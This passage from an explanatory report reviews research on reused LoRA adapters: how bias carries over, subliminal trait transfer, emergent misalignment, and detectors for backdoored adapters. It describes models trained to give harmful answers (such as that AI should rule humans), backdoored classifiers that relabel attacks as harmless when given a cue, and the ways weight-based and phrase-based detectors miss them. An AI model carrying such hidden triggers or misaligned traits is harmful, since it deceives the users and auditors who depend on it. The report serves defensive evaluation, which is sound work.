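A more natural test used photographs of faces. In the source dataset, most of the old people were men and most of the young people were women. Salman and colleagues froze a network trained on this dataset and trained a new last layer to judge age, using equal numbers of men and women in each age group. The classifier was still more likely to label men "old" and women "young".

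The two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Steed and colleagues retrained every weight, using more than 400,000 biographies and nearly 130,000 comments that had strong biases of their own. Salman and colleagues found that biases persisted most when they froze everything except the last layer. They also found that biases could survive full retraining, but mainly where the new data contained nothing to correct them.

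Steed and colleagues found something similar when they removed every mention of identity terms such as "gay" from the Wikipedia comments before fine-tuning. The classifier's biases against the various terms stayed almost the same, with a correlation of 0.93 between the old and new values. When they repeated this with a model that had no pretraining, the correlation was 0.09. RoBERTa had apparently kept what it learned about these words in pretraining, because the comments used for fine-tuning no longer contained them.

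For the engineer's firm, each study applies to a different way of using the adapter. If the firm freezes the adapter and trains a new head, its situation resembles Salman and colleagues' experiments with frozen networks, where even balanced data did not remove the bias. If it uses the adapter with the uploader's head, the fine-tuning data is the uploader's source dataset. Steed and colleagues found that fine-tuning data explains most of the bias, so the firm has a reason to find out what that dataset was. If the firm trains the adapter further on its own complaints, it can probably correct biases about groups that appear in them often, but not about groups that rarely do.

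### Did the debiasing method matter?

Steed and colleagues' result may also depend on their choice of SentDebias. *Collapsed Language Models Promote Fairness* (2024) debiased BERT in several ways, then fine-tuned it on the same kind of biographies. The table shows the percentage of men's and women's biographies that each version classified correctly. It also shows an average of the gaps between men and women within individual occupations, which gives more weight to large gaps.

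| Base model | Men | Women | Gap within occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, unchanged | 84.69 | 83.50 | 0.144 |
| SentDebias | 84.10 | 82.92 | 0.144 |
| FairFil | 83.52 | 82.78 | 0.142 |
| ADEPT | 83.64 | 84.58 | 0.121 |
| MABEL | 84.92 | 84.34 | 0.132 |

SentDebias changed almost nothing here either. MABEL halved the overall gap, from 1.2 percentage points to 0.6, and ADEPT reversed it, so that women's biographies did better. The gaps within occupations are more relevant to an employer looking for, say, surgeons, but they shrank by at most 16%. The effects of better debiasing methods do carry over to the classifier, but most of the bias remains.

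An earlier study, *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), came closer to the way people reuse adapters. The researchers fine-tuned a language model on one or more tasks while penalising bias, replaced the classification layer and then fine-tuned the whole model on a new task without the penalty. They found that the reduction in bias could carry over to the new task. Steed and colleagues regard this as compatible with their own results, since in both studies fine-tuning partly overwrote what the model had learned before.

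### Newer models

Until recently, most of this research used BERT and similar models. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama, Falcon and Mistral, which generate text, and adapted them only through instructions and examples in the prompt. The models had to identify which of two occupations a pronoun referred to, and the researchers measured how much more often a model chose each occupation when the pronoun was "he" than when it was "she". Earlier studies had often used one measure of bias for the base model and another for the adapted model, which could hide a link between the two models' biases. This study used the same measure for both and found correlations of at least 0.94 between their biases across 40 occupations.

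A high correlation means the same occupations stay biased in the same direction, but the size of the bias can change. For Llama 3 70B, the average bias fell from 22.0% to 9.9% with a plain instruction. Prompting also leaves every weight unchanged, so more of the original bias should survive than after fine-tuning.

In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) provide a closer comparison because they tested both a new head on a frozen model and a newly trained LoRA. They first fine-tuned three language models to give "men" and "women" equal probability as answers to questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" For Llama 3.1 8B, the average difference between the two probabilities fell from 0.56 to 0.06. They then used the original and debiased models to predict employment, income and credit risk from personal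 data written out as text.

They also tried adding a copy of each training example with the person's gender swapped, to weaken any link between gender and the label. The table shows the equalised odds difference between men and women for the employment task, in percentage points, where lower values are fairer.

| Classifier | Original model | Swapped copies added | Debiased model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
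| Llama, frozen with new head | 26.8 | 26.2 | 25.8 | 16.7 |
| Gemma, frozen with new head | 26.4 | 25.7 | 24.8 | 19.0 |
| Phi, frozen with new head | 28.7 | 28.1 | 26.1 | 18.1 |
| Llama with new LoRA | 27.5 | 27.5 | 26.5 | 25.5 |
| Gemma with new LoRA | 25.8 | 25.6 | 24.4 | 24.4 |
| Phi with new LoRA | 31.8 | 29.7 | 28.8 | 28.0 |

Debiasing the base model helped every time, but only a little. Removing nine-tenths of Llama's measured stereotype reduced the error gap by about one point, which supports Steed and colleagues' view that most of the bias comes from the task's own data. Swapped copies alone barely changed the frozen models' gap, much as balanced photographs had failed to correct Salman and colleagues' frozen network. Using both methods greatly reduced the frozen models' gap on this task but not on the income task, where Gemma's gap grew slightly, from 29.1 to 31.0.

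Across all three tasks, the LoRA classifiers became fairer on 23 of 27 measurements after debiasing. Three of the four exceptions came from a set of German credit records that is probably too small for a reliable comparison. On that dataset, the equalised odds difference for Llama rose from 13 to 24 points.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) separated the effects of pretraining and finetuning on bias by training LoRAs for two base models on two instruction datasets. It studied cognitive biases, which are errors of judgement like those psychologists find in people, and found that they originate in pretraining and that finetuning modifies them. Which stage matters more may therefore depend on the bias. A general habit of judgement can come from pretraining, while the link between an occupation and a pronoun appears directly in a set of biographies.

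### LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

A LoRA has far fewer weights to train than a full model, so it might learn common patterns well but handle small groups poorly. *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests this by comparing LoRAs with fully fine-tuned models trained on the same data. The tasks included detecting hate speech with Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, and judging age and gender from photographs with two image models.

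The experiments showed no consistent difference in fairness. With the smaller image model, LoRA was less accurate at predicting Black people's ages and had a larger error gap when predicting Asian people's genders. Both problems disappeared with the stronger image model. The results also depended on the fairness measure. In one gender task, LoRA looked less fair on equalised odds but about equally fair on demographic parity. Changing LoRA's rank made little difference.

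*Low-rank finetuning for LLMs* (2024), however, found cases in which LoRA kept unwanted biases or failed to reduce toxic behaviour, according to a summary by Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues. Learning too little is a fault when fine-tuning is meant to correct a model, as it was here, but it would help when the training data itself is biased.

LoRA can learn a bias when the data contains one. *BA-DPO* (2026) trained a small language model on pairs of answers in which a gender-coded feature was correlated with the preferred answer. Two rates measuring how strongly the model learned this feature reached 0.95 and 0.99 with a rank-32 LoRA, and 0.96 and 0.99 with full fine-tuning. This was a single run with one small model, and LoRA needed a learning rate ten times as high to match full fine-tuning. This result and those of Ding and colleagues suggest that findings about fully fine-tuned classifiers,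 including the DistilBERT example, are a reasonable guide to LoRAs trained on the same data.

Merging can also affect how fairly a classifier treats different groups. Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 2 7B on hate-speech data about each gender or racial group, then added the weight changes together. Compared with LoRA or ordinary fine-tuning, the merged model did better for some groups and worse for others, with no clear pattern. Adjusting how heavily the weight changes were weighted could improve fairness with little loss of accuracy. However, they merged full weight changes, not LoRAs, and some groups were tiny, with only 114 examples in the whole dataset about non-binary people. They also cite earlier theoretical work showing that a system made of fair parts can be unfair as a whole, so a firm that merges two adapters needs to test the result even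 if it has tested each one.

### Ordinary training data and changes in fairness

An uploader can change how fairly a model behaves without using biased data. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* fine-tuned four chat models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B) on ordinary conversations that other researchers had cleaned, and tested the models' safety and fairness before and after.

The study compared LoRA (with a rank of 4), IA³, Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning. IA³ multiplies some of the model's internal values by learned factors. Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning leave the model unchanged and add learned vectors to its input. The researchers discarded 29 models that had failed or could no longer hold a useful conversation, which left 235 to compare.

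In the safety test, each model received 330 harmful requests, and another model judged the replies. The average share of safe replies fell by 2.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. LoRA and IA³ tended to improve safety slightly, while the two methods that add input vectors tended to reduce it. Among the base models, Gemma became significantly less safe on average, and Mistral's results varied the most.

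The fairness test used nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions. In one, a boy and a girl stay behind to talk to their mathematics teacher, and the model has to say who is bad at mathematics. The right answer is "unknown", unless a longer version of the story reveals it. The bias score for the longer versions is

$$2 \times \frac{\text{stereotyped answers}}{\text{answers other than "unknown"}} - 1$$

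so zero means that stereotyped and opposite answers are equally common. For the short, ambiguous versions, the researchers multiply this kind of score by the share of wrong answers. For example, if a model answers 100 ambiguous questions and says "unknown" to 60, and 30 of its other 40 answers follow the stereotype, its score is (2 × 30/40 − 1) × 0.4 = 0.2.

Accuracy on the ambiguous questions fell significantly overall. A quarter of the fine-tuned models lost 13 percentage points or more, and a quarter of those based on Llama lost at least 30. The largest drops were on questions about sexual orientation and nationality. IA³ showed no significant decline on any fairness measure and kept its accuracy on ambiguous questions better than LoRA did. No method consistently reduced the bias scores.

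A model that stops answering "unknown" may be guessing more often without having become more prejudiced, since its wrong answers may go in both directions. The firm should still care, because a classifier that guesses about people from too little evidence can do harm whichever way it errs.

The two conversation datasets had similar effects, and so did a set of programming exercises in a follow-up with 96 more models. Knowing that an adapter's source dataset was harmless would therefore not have told a user how fair the adapted model was. The base model and the type of adapter were better indicators of fairness. The study never compared clean data with biased data, so it doesn't show that source datasets rarely matter.

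### Adapters that reduce bias

Adapters can also carry corrections for bias. Lauscher and colleagues introduced one such method, ADELE, in 2021, and the software package *FairLangProc* (2025) includes it. ADELE adds one bottleneck adapter to each layer of a language model. According to *FairDistillation* (2022), Lauscher's team trained these adapters on a third of BERT's original training text, altered to balance the groups it mentioned. For example, a sentence about a male doctor might get a matching copy about a female doctor.

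In *Parameter-efficient Modularised Bias Mitigation via AdapterFusion* (2023), one adapter learns the task and others learn to remove particular biases. Another small module learns to combine their outputs. A user can turn the bias removal on or off without retraining the task adapter.

The evidence is mixed on whether such a correction survives further training. *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models* (2023) debiased BERT and GPT-2, an early text-generating model, and then trained them to work out which person a pronoun refers to. The adapter version of BERT ended up much less biased than the fully fine-tuned one, but the adapter version of GPT-2 was slightly more biased than its fully fine-tuned counterpart.

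*Unlabeled Debiasing in Downstream Tasks via Class-wise Low Variance Regularization* (2024) found less protection. The study trained bottleneck adapters for two classification tasks on ordinary BERT and on a version that other researchers had debiased for gender, then tested how well a second classifier could tell a person's gender from the adapted model's vectors. On one of the tasks, the second classifier did better with the debiased version than with ordinary BERT. Gender information was therefore still available to a new head, though the test doesn't show whether the head used it.

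A correction may last better when the user doesn't train the adapter further. *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (2025) trained LoRAs to stop models from favouring an answer because of its position in a multiple-choice list. Each LoRA was trained on one dataset and tested on others without further training. The models' answers changed less when the order of the options changed, and their accuracy varied less too. But another measure of the same bias did not improve, and for one model trained on medical questions it became much worse. Because this bias concerns answer order rather than people, the results are weak evidence of whether a correction for gender bias would transfer as well.

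*Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints* (2025) proposes a way for a developer to build a fairer classifier using data on people's gender or race that it may not see. A compliance officer at another organisation holds the data, and the two exchange only LoRAs. Unlike someone downloading an adapter from a hub, the developer knows who made it and why.

### No measurements of strangers' adapters

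None of these experiments measured social bias in an adapter that a stranger had uploaded to a hub. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* used hub metadata to choose realistic settings, but the researchers trained every adapter they tested. The DistilBERT classifier is publicly available, but it is a full model, not an adapter, and Hugging Face maintains it. D Souza and colleagues warn that reused adapters may carry biases from the base model or from other adapters in a collection, and that choosing the wrong adapter can make these biases worse. They recommend testing across groups of users but don't report doing so themselves.

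The laboratory results show that a classifier can inherit a bias through frozen weights, and that a LoRA can learn one from its training data. They don't show how common or how large such biases are among the adapters on hubs. Researchers could measure this without much difficulty by downloading many sentiment adapters for one base model, freezing them, training a new head on each with the same labelled messages, and then swapping country names in a test set.

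The firm can run a small version of this test with the two heads from its accuracy check, one trained with the adapter and one without. It can take 200 complaints, add a neutral sentence such as "I am writing from France" to each, then change the country and count how often the label changes. If the label changes for 3% of complaints without the adapter and 11% with it, the adapter has made the classifier more sensitive to the country name. If the figures are 11% and 12%, most of the problem comes from the base model or the firm's own examples, and a different adapter is unlikely to solve it.

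Comparing models' internal vectors can also help detect changes in bias. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) measured how these vectors shifted between a base model and its fine-tuned version, and found that the shift was related to the change in biased output, including for LoRAs. The method needs the original base model.

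## Experiments in which harmless-looking training data carried a hidden trait

Even if every uploader named the source dataset truthfully and published all of its examples, inspecting the data would not always reveal what an adapter passes on. The engineer could check the film reviews behind an adapter for skewed labels that cause bias, but two lines of research since 2025 have found effects that such a check could miss. In experiments on subliminal learning, models picked up a trait from data that showed no trace of it. In experiments on emergent misalignment, the fault was visible in the data, but training on it also changed the models' behaviour on subjects that did not appear there.

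### Number lists that pass on a favourite animal

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning in 2025. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the main experiment with two copies of one language model. They gave one copy, the teacher, a system prompt (an instruction placed before the user's text) saying that it loved a certain animal. The teacher then continued lists of random numbers. The researchers filtered out every answer that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers, and used 10,000 of the rest to train a rank-8 LoRA for the other copy, the student, which never saw the system prompt. They then asked the student to name its favourite animal. A control student received the same training on numbers from a model without that system prompt.

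In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment on Qwen2.5-7B with a teacher that favored cats. The untrained model answered "cat" 3.1% of the time, the control student 2.9% and that teacher's student 91.1%.

The effect varies widely by model and by trait. Van der Weijden and colleagues also tested politicians, and the share of Qwen's answers that mentioned Trump rose from about 0.06% in the control to 78%. The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral. Even in Qwen, training on numbers from teachers that favored dogs, tigers or elephants made the student less likely to name those animals.

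Reading the numbers would not have revealed the trait. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's lists from ordinary ones. Given one list of each kind, it identified the teacher's about 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. More ordinary text can also carry a trait. When Li and colleagues had the cat-loving teacher answer medical questions instead, its student then named cats 34.3% of the time.

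### Why copying one output changes another

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a teacher and a student that start from the same weights. Suppose training has changed the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta_T$. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the outputs on the unrelated task respond to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its own weights change by

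$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^\top J\, \Delta_T$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Multiplying the two changes together gives

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

so the step can't take the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the task is.

A model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, both starting at zero, shows how this works. Its output on the number task is $a + b$, and its preference for cats is $a$. Training the teacher to prefer cats raises its $a$ to 1, which also raises its number output to 1. The student learns only to match that number. Since $a$ and $b$ affect the number equally, training raises both to 0.5, and the student ends up with half the teacher's preference for cats. In a different model whose number output depended on $b$ and a third weight, matching the teacher's number would leave $a$ at zero.

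*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem guarantees only the first step near the shared start, whereas real training takes many steps. The theorem also assumes a teacher whose weights have changed, while most of the experiments only give the teacher a prompt. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for prompted teachers. They found that the prompt shifts the model's internal vectors in a fairly constant direction, and that the student learns nearly the same shift. Undoing the shift in the trained student removed more than half of the acquired preference. For four animals, including frogs and giraffes, adding the shift directly to the untrained model had no effect, and the preference didn't pass to the student.

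### Sharing a base model

The theorem suggests that transfer works best when teacher and student are the same model, and experiments largely confirm this. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same one million lists of numbers, generated by a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while the Llama student did so in only a few percent.

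Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much the teacher and student need to have in common. They mainly used Pythia, a family of small models whose versions differ in their random starting weights or in the order of their pretraining text. They counted how many students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. The last column gives the median rise in the animal's probability among those students only.

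| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not text order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Text order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Transfer can therefore happen without a shared base model, but it is far stronger and more reliable with one. This advantage may not hold when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from finished text. With that method, Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and pairs of identical models had no consistent advantage.

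This condition matters for adapters because each one is made for a particular base model. All new LoRAs for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct start from the same weights, so if another copy of that model wrote the training data, teacher and student match exactly. For instance, the base model of the *MarineSparkLM-4B* adapter wrote 95% of the adapter's training data. That alone isn't alarming, since an unaltered base model has no special trait to pass on to its own copy. Training is risky when the model that writes the data has an unusual system prompt or has been fine-tuned, perhaps with a stranger's adapter.

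### Do small adapters make it worse?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that how well a trait passed depended on the LoRA's rank. A preference for cats passed best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, and neither passed with full fine-tuning. Lawrence Feng's reply on LessWrong, *subliminal learning happens at every rank*, traced this pattern to using one learning rate for all ranks. With the rate tuned and enough data, the trait passed at every rank and with full fine-tuning. Low ranks needed only 10,000 examples, while full fine-tuning needed hundreds of thousands. Subliminal learning therefore doesn't depend on LoRA, though a low-rank LoRA seems to need the least data to pick up a trait.

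Many hobbyists have even less data than that. *MarineSparkLM-4B* used 2,295 examples, whereas *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually rely on tens of thousands. Repeating a small set many times is much less effective than adding new examples. Learning from the teacher's probabilities requires less data, and Tang and colleagues got about 90% of the full effect this way from a few hundred texts.

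How strongly a trait shows can also depend on the prompt. Nief and colleagues trained a rank-32 LoRA on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher model, with Qwen's default system prompt in place. The trained model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with that prompt and in 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% before training. Testing an adapter with a different prompt from the one used in training could therefore easily miss a trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 colours and found that students sometimes pick up a similar trait more strongly than the teacher's own, so testing only for the teacher's trait could also miss what was passed on.

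It is less clear whether anything more complex than a preference can pass this way. With the usual prompted teacher, *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer in only one of four models, and none for a more complex bias, the claim that AI is superior to humans. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that complex traits, including skills and planted behaviours, could transfer. But its students learned from the teacher's probabilities, and its LoRAs altered only the attention layers, a non-standard choice that strengthened the effect.

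### Bad code and broad misbehaviour

Emergent misalignment involves training data with a real fault. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes and not tell the user about them. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should rule over people. A control model trained on secure code didn't show the effect. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives the rate of harmful answers as 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had picked because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

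In another control, Betley's team trained a model on similar insecure code, but with requests explaining that it was for teaching, and found no such misbehaviour. A disclosure such as "code with security holes" would fit both datasets. The finding may not generalise, though. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of open-weight models in which the teaching version also raised misbehaviour above the base model's level, and the paper's own tests did not distinguish the two versions either.

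Schreiber and Goldstein replicated the effect in GPT-4o, then trained rank-32 LoRAs for 12 open-weight models on 5,400 examples of secure or insecure code. They had each model complete 240 neutral sentences, such as one about what to do after a betrayal. For that sentence, DeepSeek-V3.1's completion after training on secure code was to "end the friendship", while its completion after training on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun. Another model scored the completions from 0 to 10, and the researchers compared the average scores for secure and insecure training.

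Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were clearly worse after insecure training in both runs. Three more were worse in one run but not the other, though the runs differed only in their random seed. DeepSeek had learned at least 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, before any broader misbehaviour appeared. Adapters saved at steps 8 and 40 would therefore behave very differently, even though they share a dataset and base model.

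Smaller models may still be vulnerable despite these failures to replicate, because insecure code seems to be a weak trigger. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which Qwen3-32B showed no misalignment after training on insecure code but about 42% after training on bad medical advice. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained LoRAs on harmful answers about medicine, finance or sport, and found that models with 7 to 14 billion weights misbehaved well outside the subject of their training.

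The smallest adapters in this research are rank-1 LoRAs. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which questions how robust the effect is, uses a 2025 set-up that produced the effect with a single rank-1 LoRA on Qwen2.5-14B. The largest matrices inside that model's layers measure 5,120 by 13,824, so a rank-1 LoRA for one of them has 5,120 + 13,824 = 18,944 weights, about a fiftieth of the number in the bottleneck adapter for BERT-base described earlier.

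The leading explanation for why such a small change has such a broad effect is that the base model already contains the bad behaviour. Pretraining text contains many villains and liars, and training on harmful answers may strengthen the model's general tendency to write like one of them. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found an internal "toxic persona" direction, and adjusting it raised or lowered misbehaviour. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar directions in four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Strengthening just one of these directions made up to 62% of a normal model's answers misaligned.

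Some of the measured change may simply be damage to the model. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open-weight models and found that all of them became less coherent after this kind of training. The two newest, Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, were the least affected by misalignment, but newer models did not consistently do better.

### What this could mean for a classifier

A complaints classifier only outputs a label, so a trait inherited from an adapter would have to show up as wrong labels rather than as threats or a stated favourite animal. None of these experiments tested for this in a text classifier built on an adapter, and none used BERT or bottleneck adapters, so what follows is partly inference.

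The clearest evidence that a classifier can learn this way comes from a small network that reads handwritten digits. Li and colleagues gave the network extra outputs with no meaning. They trained a teacher to recognise digits, then trained a student only to copy the teacher's extra outputs on random noise. The student recognised 75.2% of digits when it started from the teacher's initial weights and 9.5% when it did not, which is no better than guessing. It still recognised 73.1% when only the shared layers could change and both sets of outputs stayed fixed. A classification skill can therefore pass through the inner layers, which are the part of a model that an adapter changes.

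Labels can also carry a trait. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, found that training a model on a biased model's choices between neutral texts could shift the trained model's preferences, measured by its answers to multiple-choice questions.

If the firm freezes an adapter and trains a new head, the kind of shift that Blank and colleagues describe may do little harm. Suppose the adapter adds the same vector $v$ to the final vector $h$ of every complaint. A linear head with weights $w$ and constant $c$ then computes

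$$w \cdot (h + v) + c = w \cdot h + (c + w \cdot v)$$

so training can cancel the shift by adjusting the constant. If the firm keeps the uploader's head and merges in a second adapter that adds such a shift, nothing corrects it, and borderline complaints could change category. A shift that varies from one complaint to another would be harder to cancel in either case.

Askin and colleagues found that misalignment spread more readily to prompts with the same task as the training data, such as giving advice, than to prompts on the same subject. It was also rarer on prompts that left little room for a harmful but sensible answer. Sorting complaints into billing and delivery leaves almost no room for one, while judging whether a message is abusive or whether a piece of advice is safe leaves more, so classifiers for those judgments would be the most useful to test.

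### What a dataset label would need to record

A dataset's name, or even the full dataset, leaves out several things that changed the results in these experiments. A more useful label would include:

- **The model that wrote the data**, with its exact version, so that users can see whether it matches the adapter's base model.
- **Anything that had altered that model**, such as a system prompt, fine-tuning or another adapter. Askin and colleagues showed that a misaligned teacher can pass on its misalignment through harmless examples.
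- **The writing model's own training data.** Tang and colleagues trained teachers on documents that expressed a love of bears. Moving those statements from the end of each document to the start left the teachers about as fond of bears but greatly reduced what their students picked up.
- **What the adapter learned from**: finished text, the teacher's probabilities or its choices between texts.
- **The number of distinct examples, the prompt format, the random seed and the number of training steps.**
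- **Any known faults in the answers**, and whether the requests had asked for them.

California's AB 2013 requires developers to disclose whether they used synthetic data, but that disclosure would cover only a small part of this list. Publishing the training examples would also help. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that the weight changes such data would cause in training are correlated with the teacher's hidden shift, so an auditor with the data and the right model might detect a trait that can't be found by reading the examples.

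An uploader who didn't know that the model that wrote the training data had a trait could fill in every line truthfully without mentioning it. But the next user could then get a copy of that model and question it, which is much easier than finding a trait in 10,000 lists of numbers.

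## Tests that look for deliberately altered adapters

Researchers have deliberately trained adapters to misbehave only when a particular cue appears, such as a secret phrase, and ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal them. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained LoRAs to label prompts as attacks or harmless. On 116 test prompts without the cue, groups of altered adapters averaged between 94.5% and 96.8% accuracy, compared with 95.7% for a clean adapter.

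Detectors examine either the adapter's weights or the model's behaviour. A weight-based detector needs only the adapter file, so a hub could scan every upload without guessing the cue that triggers the altered behaviour. A behavioural detector runs the adapted model on chosen inputs and checks for odd results.

### Twenty numbers from one layer

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, built a weight-based detector for LoRAs. It reads the weight changes to four matrices in one late layer of the model. These matrices belong to the attention mechanism, which lets the vector for each word draw on the vectors for other words. For each matrix, the detector computes five statistics:

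- the largest singular value, $\sigma_1$
- the Frobenius norm
- the largest singular value's share of the sum of all the singular values
- the entropy of these shares, $-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$, where $p_j$ is the share of singular value $j$
- the kurtosis of the matrix entries, which is high when a few entries are much larger or smaller than the rest.

Entropy is highest when the singular values are equal. Two invented rank-4 LoRAs show how the norm, the largest value's share and the entropy differ as statistics. The first has singular values of 5, 5, 5 and 5, and the second has 9, 3, 3 and 1. Both have a norm of 10, but the largest value's share is 25% in the first and 56% in the second, and the entropy falls from 1.39 to 1.12. The researchers expected altered adapters to look more like the second, because a simple link between a cue and a response may need only a few strong directions.

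A logistic regression then combines the 20 numbers. It puts them on a common scale, multiplies each by a learned weight, adds them up and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The detector flags any adapter whose score reaches a threshold.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained a separate detector for each of three base models: Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. They set up each detector with 400 clean and 100 altered LoRAs and tested it on another 50 of each. All three classified every test adapter correctly.

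No single statistic did this well on all three models. The researchers measured each one by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random altered adapter as more suspicious than a random clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The largest singular value and the norm scored between 0.57 and 0.65, averaged over the four matrices, while the other three statistics scored between 0.75 and 0.98. The best statistic differed for each base model.

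An earlier workshop version, *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, tested only adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, 400 clean and 100 altered. It reported 97% accuracy and a false-positive rate below 2%. If those figures cover all 500 adapters, the detector made about 15 mistakes, and at least half of them were altered adapters that it missed.

The later test produced no false alarms among 50 clean adapters, but this doesn't establish a lower false-positive rate, because the true rate could still be as high as about 6% at 95% confidence. The test adapters also closely resembled the ones used to set up the detector. The clean ones came from four of the same eight datasets, with different random seeds. None of those four was a classification dataset, so the test didn't measure how often the detector would wrongly flag a film-review adapter.

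### A list of phrases

Lelle's behavioural test starts with 60 prompts that a clean adapter would label as attacks. It puts each of 21 phrases in front of each prompt and records how often the label changes to "harmless". The main statistic is the gap between the most effective phrase's rate of label changes and the average rate across all the phrases. For one altered adapter, these rates were 53% and 9%, a gap of 44 percentage points. The test also uses the average rate to detect adapters that respond to many of the phrases.

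Lelle set the thresholds just high enough that they flagged none of four clean adapters for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The threshold for the gap was 0.025. Lelle then used the same thresholds on adapters for two other base models.

| Base model and phrase list | Clean adapters flagged | Altered adapters flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, some phrases similar to the cue | 0 of 4 | 30 of 30 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, no similar phrases | 0 of 4 | 25 or 26 of 30, depending on the statistic |
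| Qwen2.5-7B, some similar phrases | 0 of 1 | 6 of 6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, some similar phrases | 0 of 1 | 3 of 3 |

The test therefore worked without retuning on a larger model and on one from another company, but two clean adapters are far too few to estimate its false alarm rate on those models.

The test did much worse with a different cue, even on the original base model. When the list contained nothing similar to the new cue, the three altered adapters had gaps of 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, while a clean one had a gap of 0.029. The usual threshold would have flagged the clean adapter and missed at least one of the altered ones. The average did better, flagging two of the three altered adapters and not the clean one.

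A defender also can't easily predict which phrases will count as similar. After the same training, the Qwen and Llama models reacted to different parts of the cue, so a list of phrases that works well for one model may work badly for another.

### A different weight threshold for each model and rank

Lelle also tried a weight-based detector, which takes less than a second per adapter on an ordinary processor. It calculates the Frobenius norm of each weight change, adjusts it for matrix size, and measures how much these norms vary across the adapter. The table shows the AUC for two of the 19 statistics Lelle tested, this variation and the average norm.

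| Base model | Clean and altered adapters | Variation in norms | Average norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4 and 30 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 and 19 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3 and 3 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

On the 7B model, the norms varied more with the random seed than with the alteration. The best statistic caught only 9 of the 19 altered adapters at a threshold that flagged no clean ones.

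The perfect score for Llama is weak evidence. A statistic unrelated to alteration would still separate three clean adapters from three altered ones by chance 10% of the time, counting cases where the altered ones score higher and cases where they score lower. With 19 statistics to choose from, about two should do so. Four did, but three of those were averages of norms and measured much the same thing.

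Thresholds also depend on the LoRA's rank. When Lelle applied the threshold for rank 16 to other adapters for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the test missed all three altered adapters of rank 8 and flagged all three clean ones of rank 32. An auditor can read an adapter's rank from its configuration file and use a threshold for that rank, but would need clean adapters of the same rank to set it.

Altered adapters are harder to detect on real hubs. In Lelle's main experiment, their norms were only about 0.4% to 3% higher than those of clean adapters, depending on the type of matrix. The four adapters that passed Aharon and colleagues' audit, all for the same Llama model, had total norms between 1.07 and 16.62. Differences in task, learning rate and training length could easily hide a change of 3%. To set a useful threshold, an auditor would probably have to train clean adapters with the uploader's recipe, which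 is often missing from the card.

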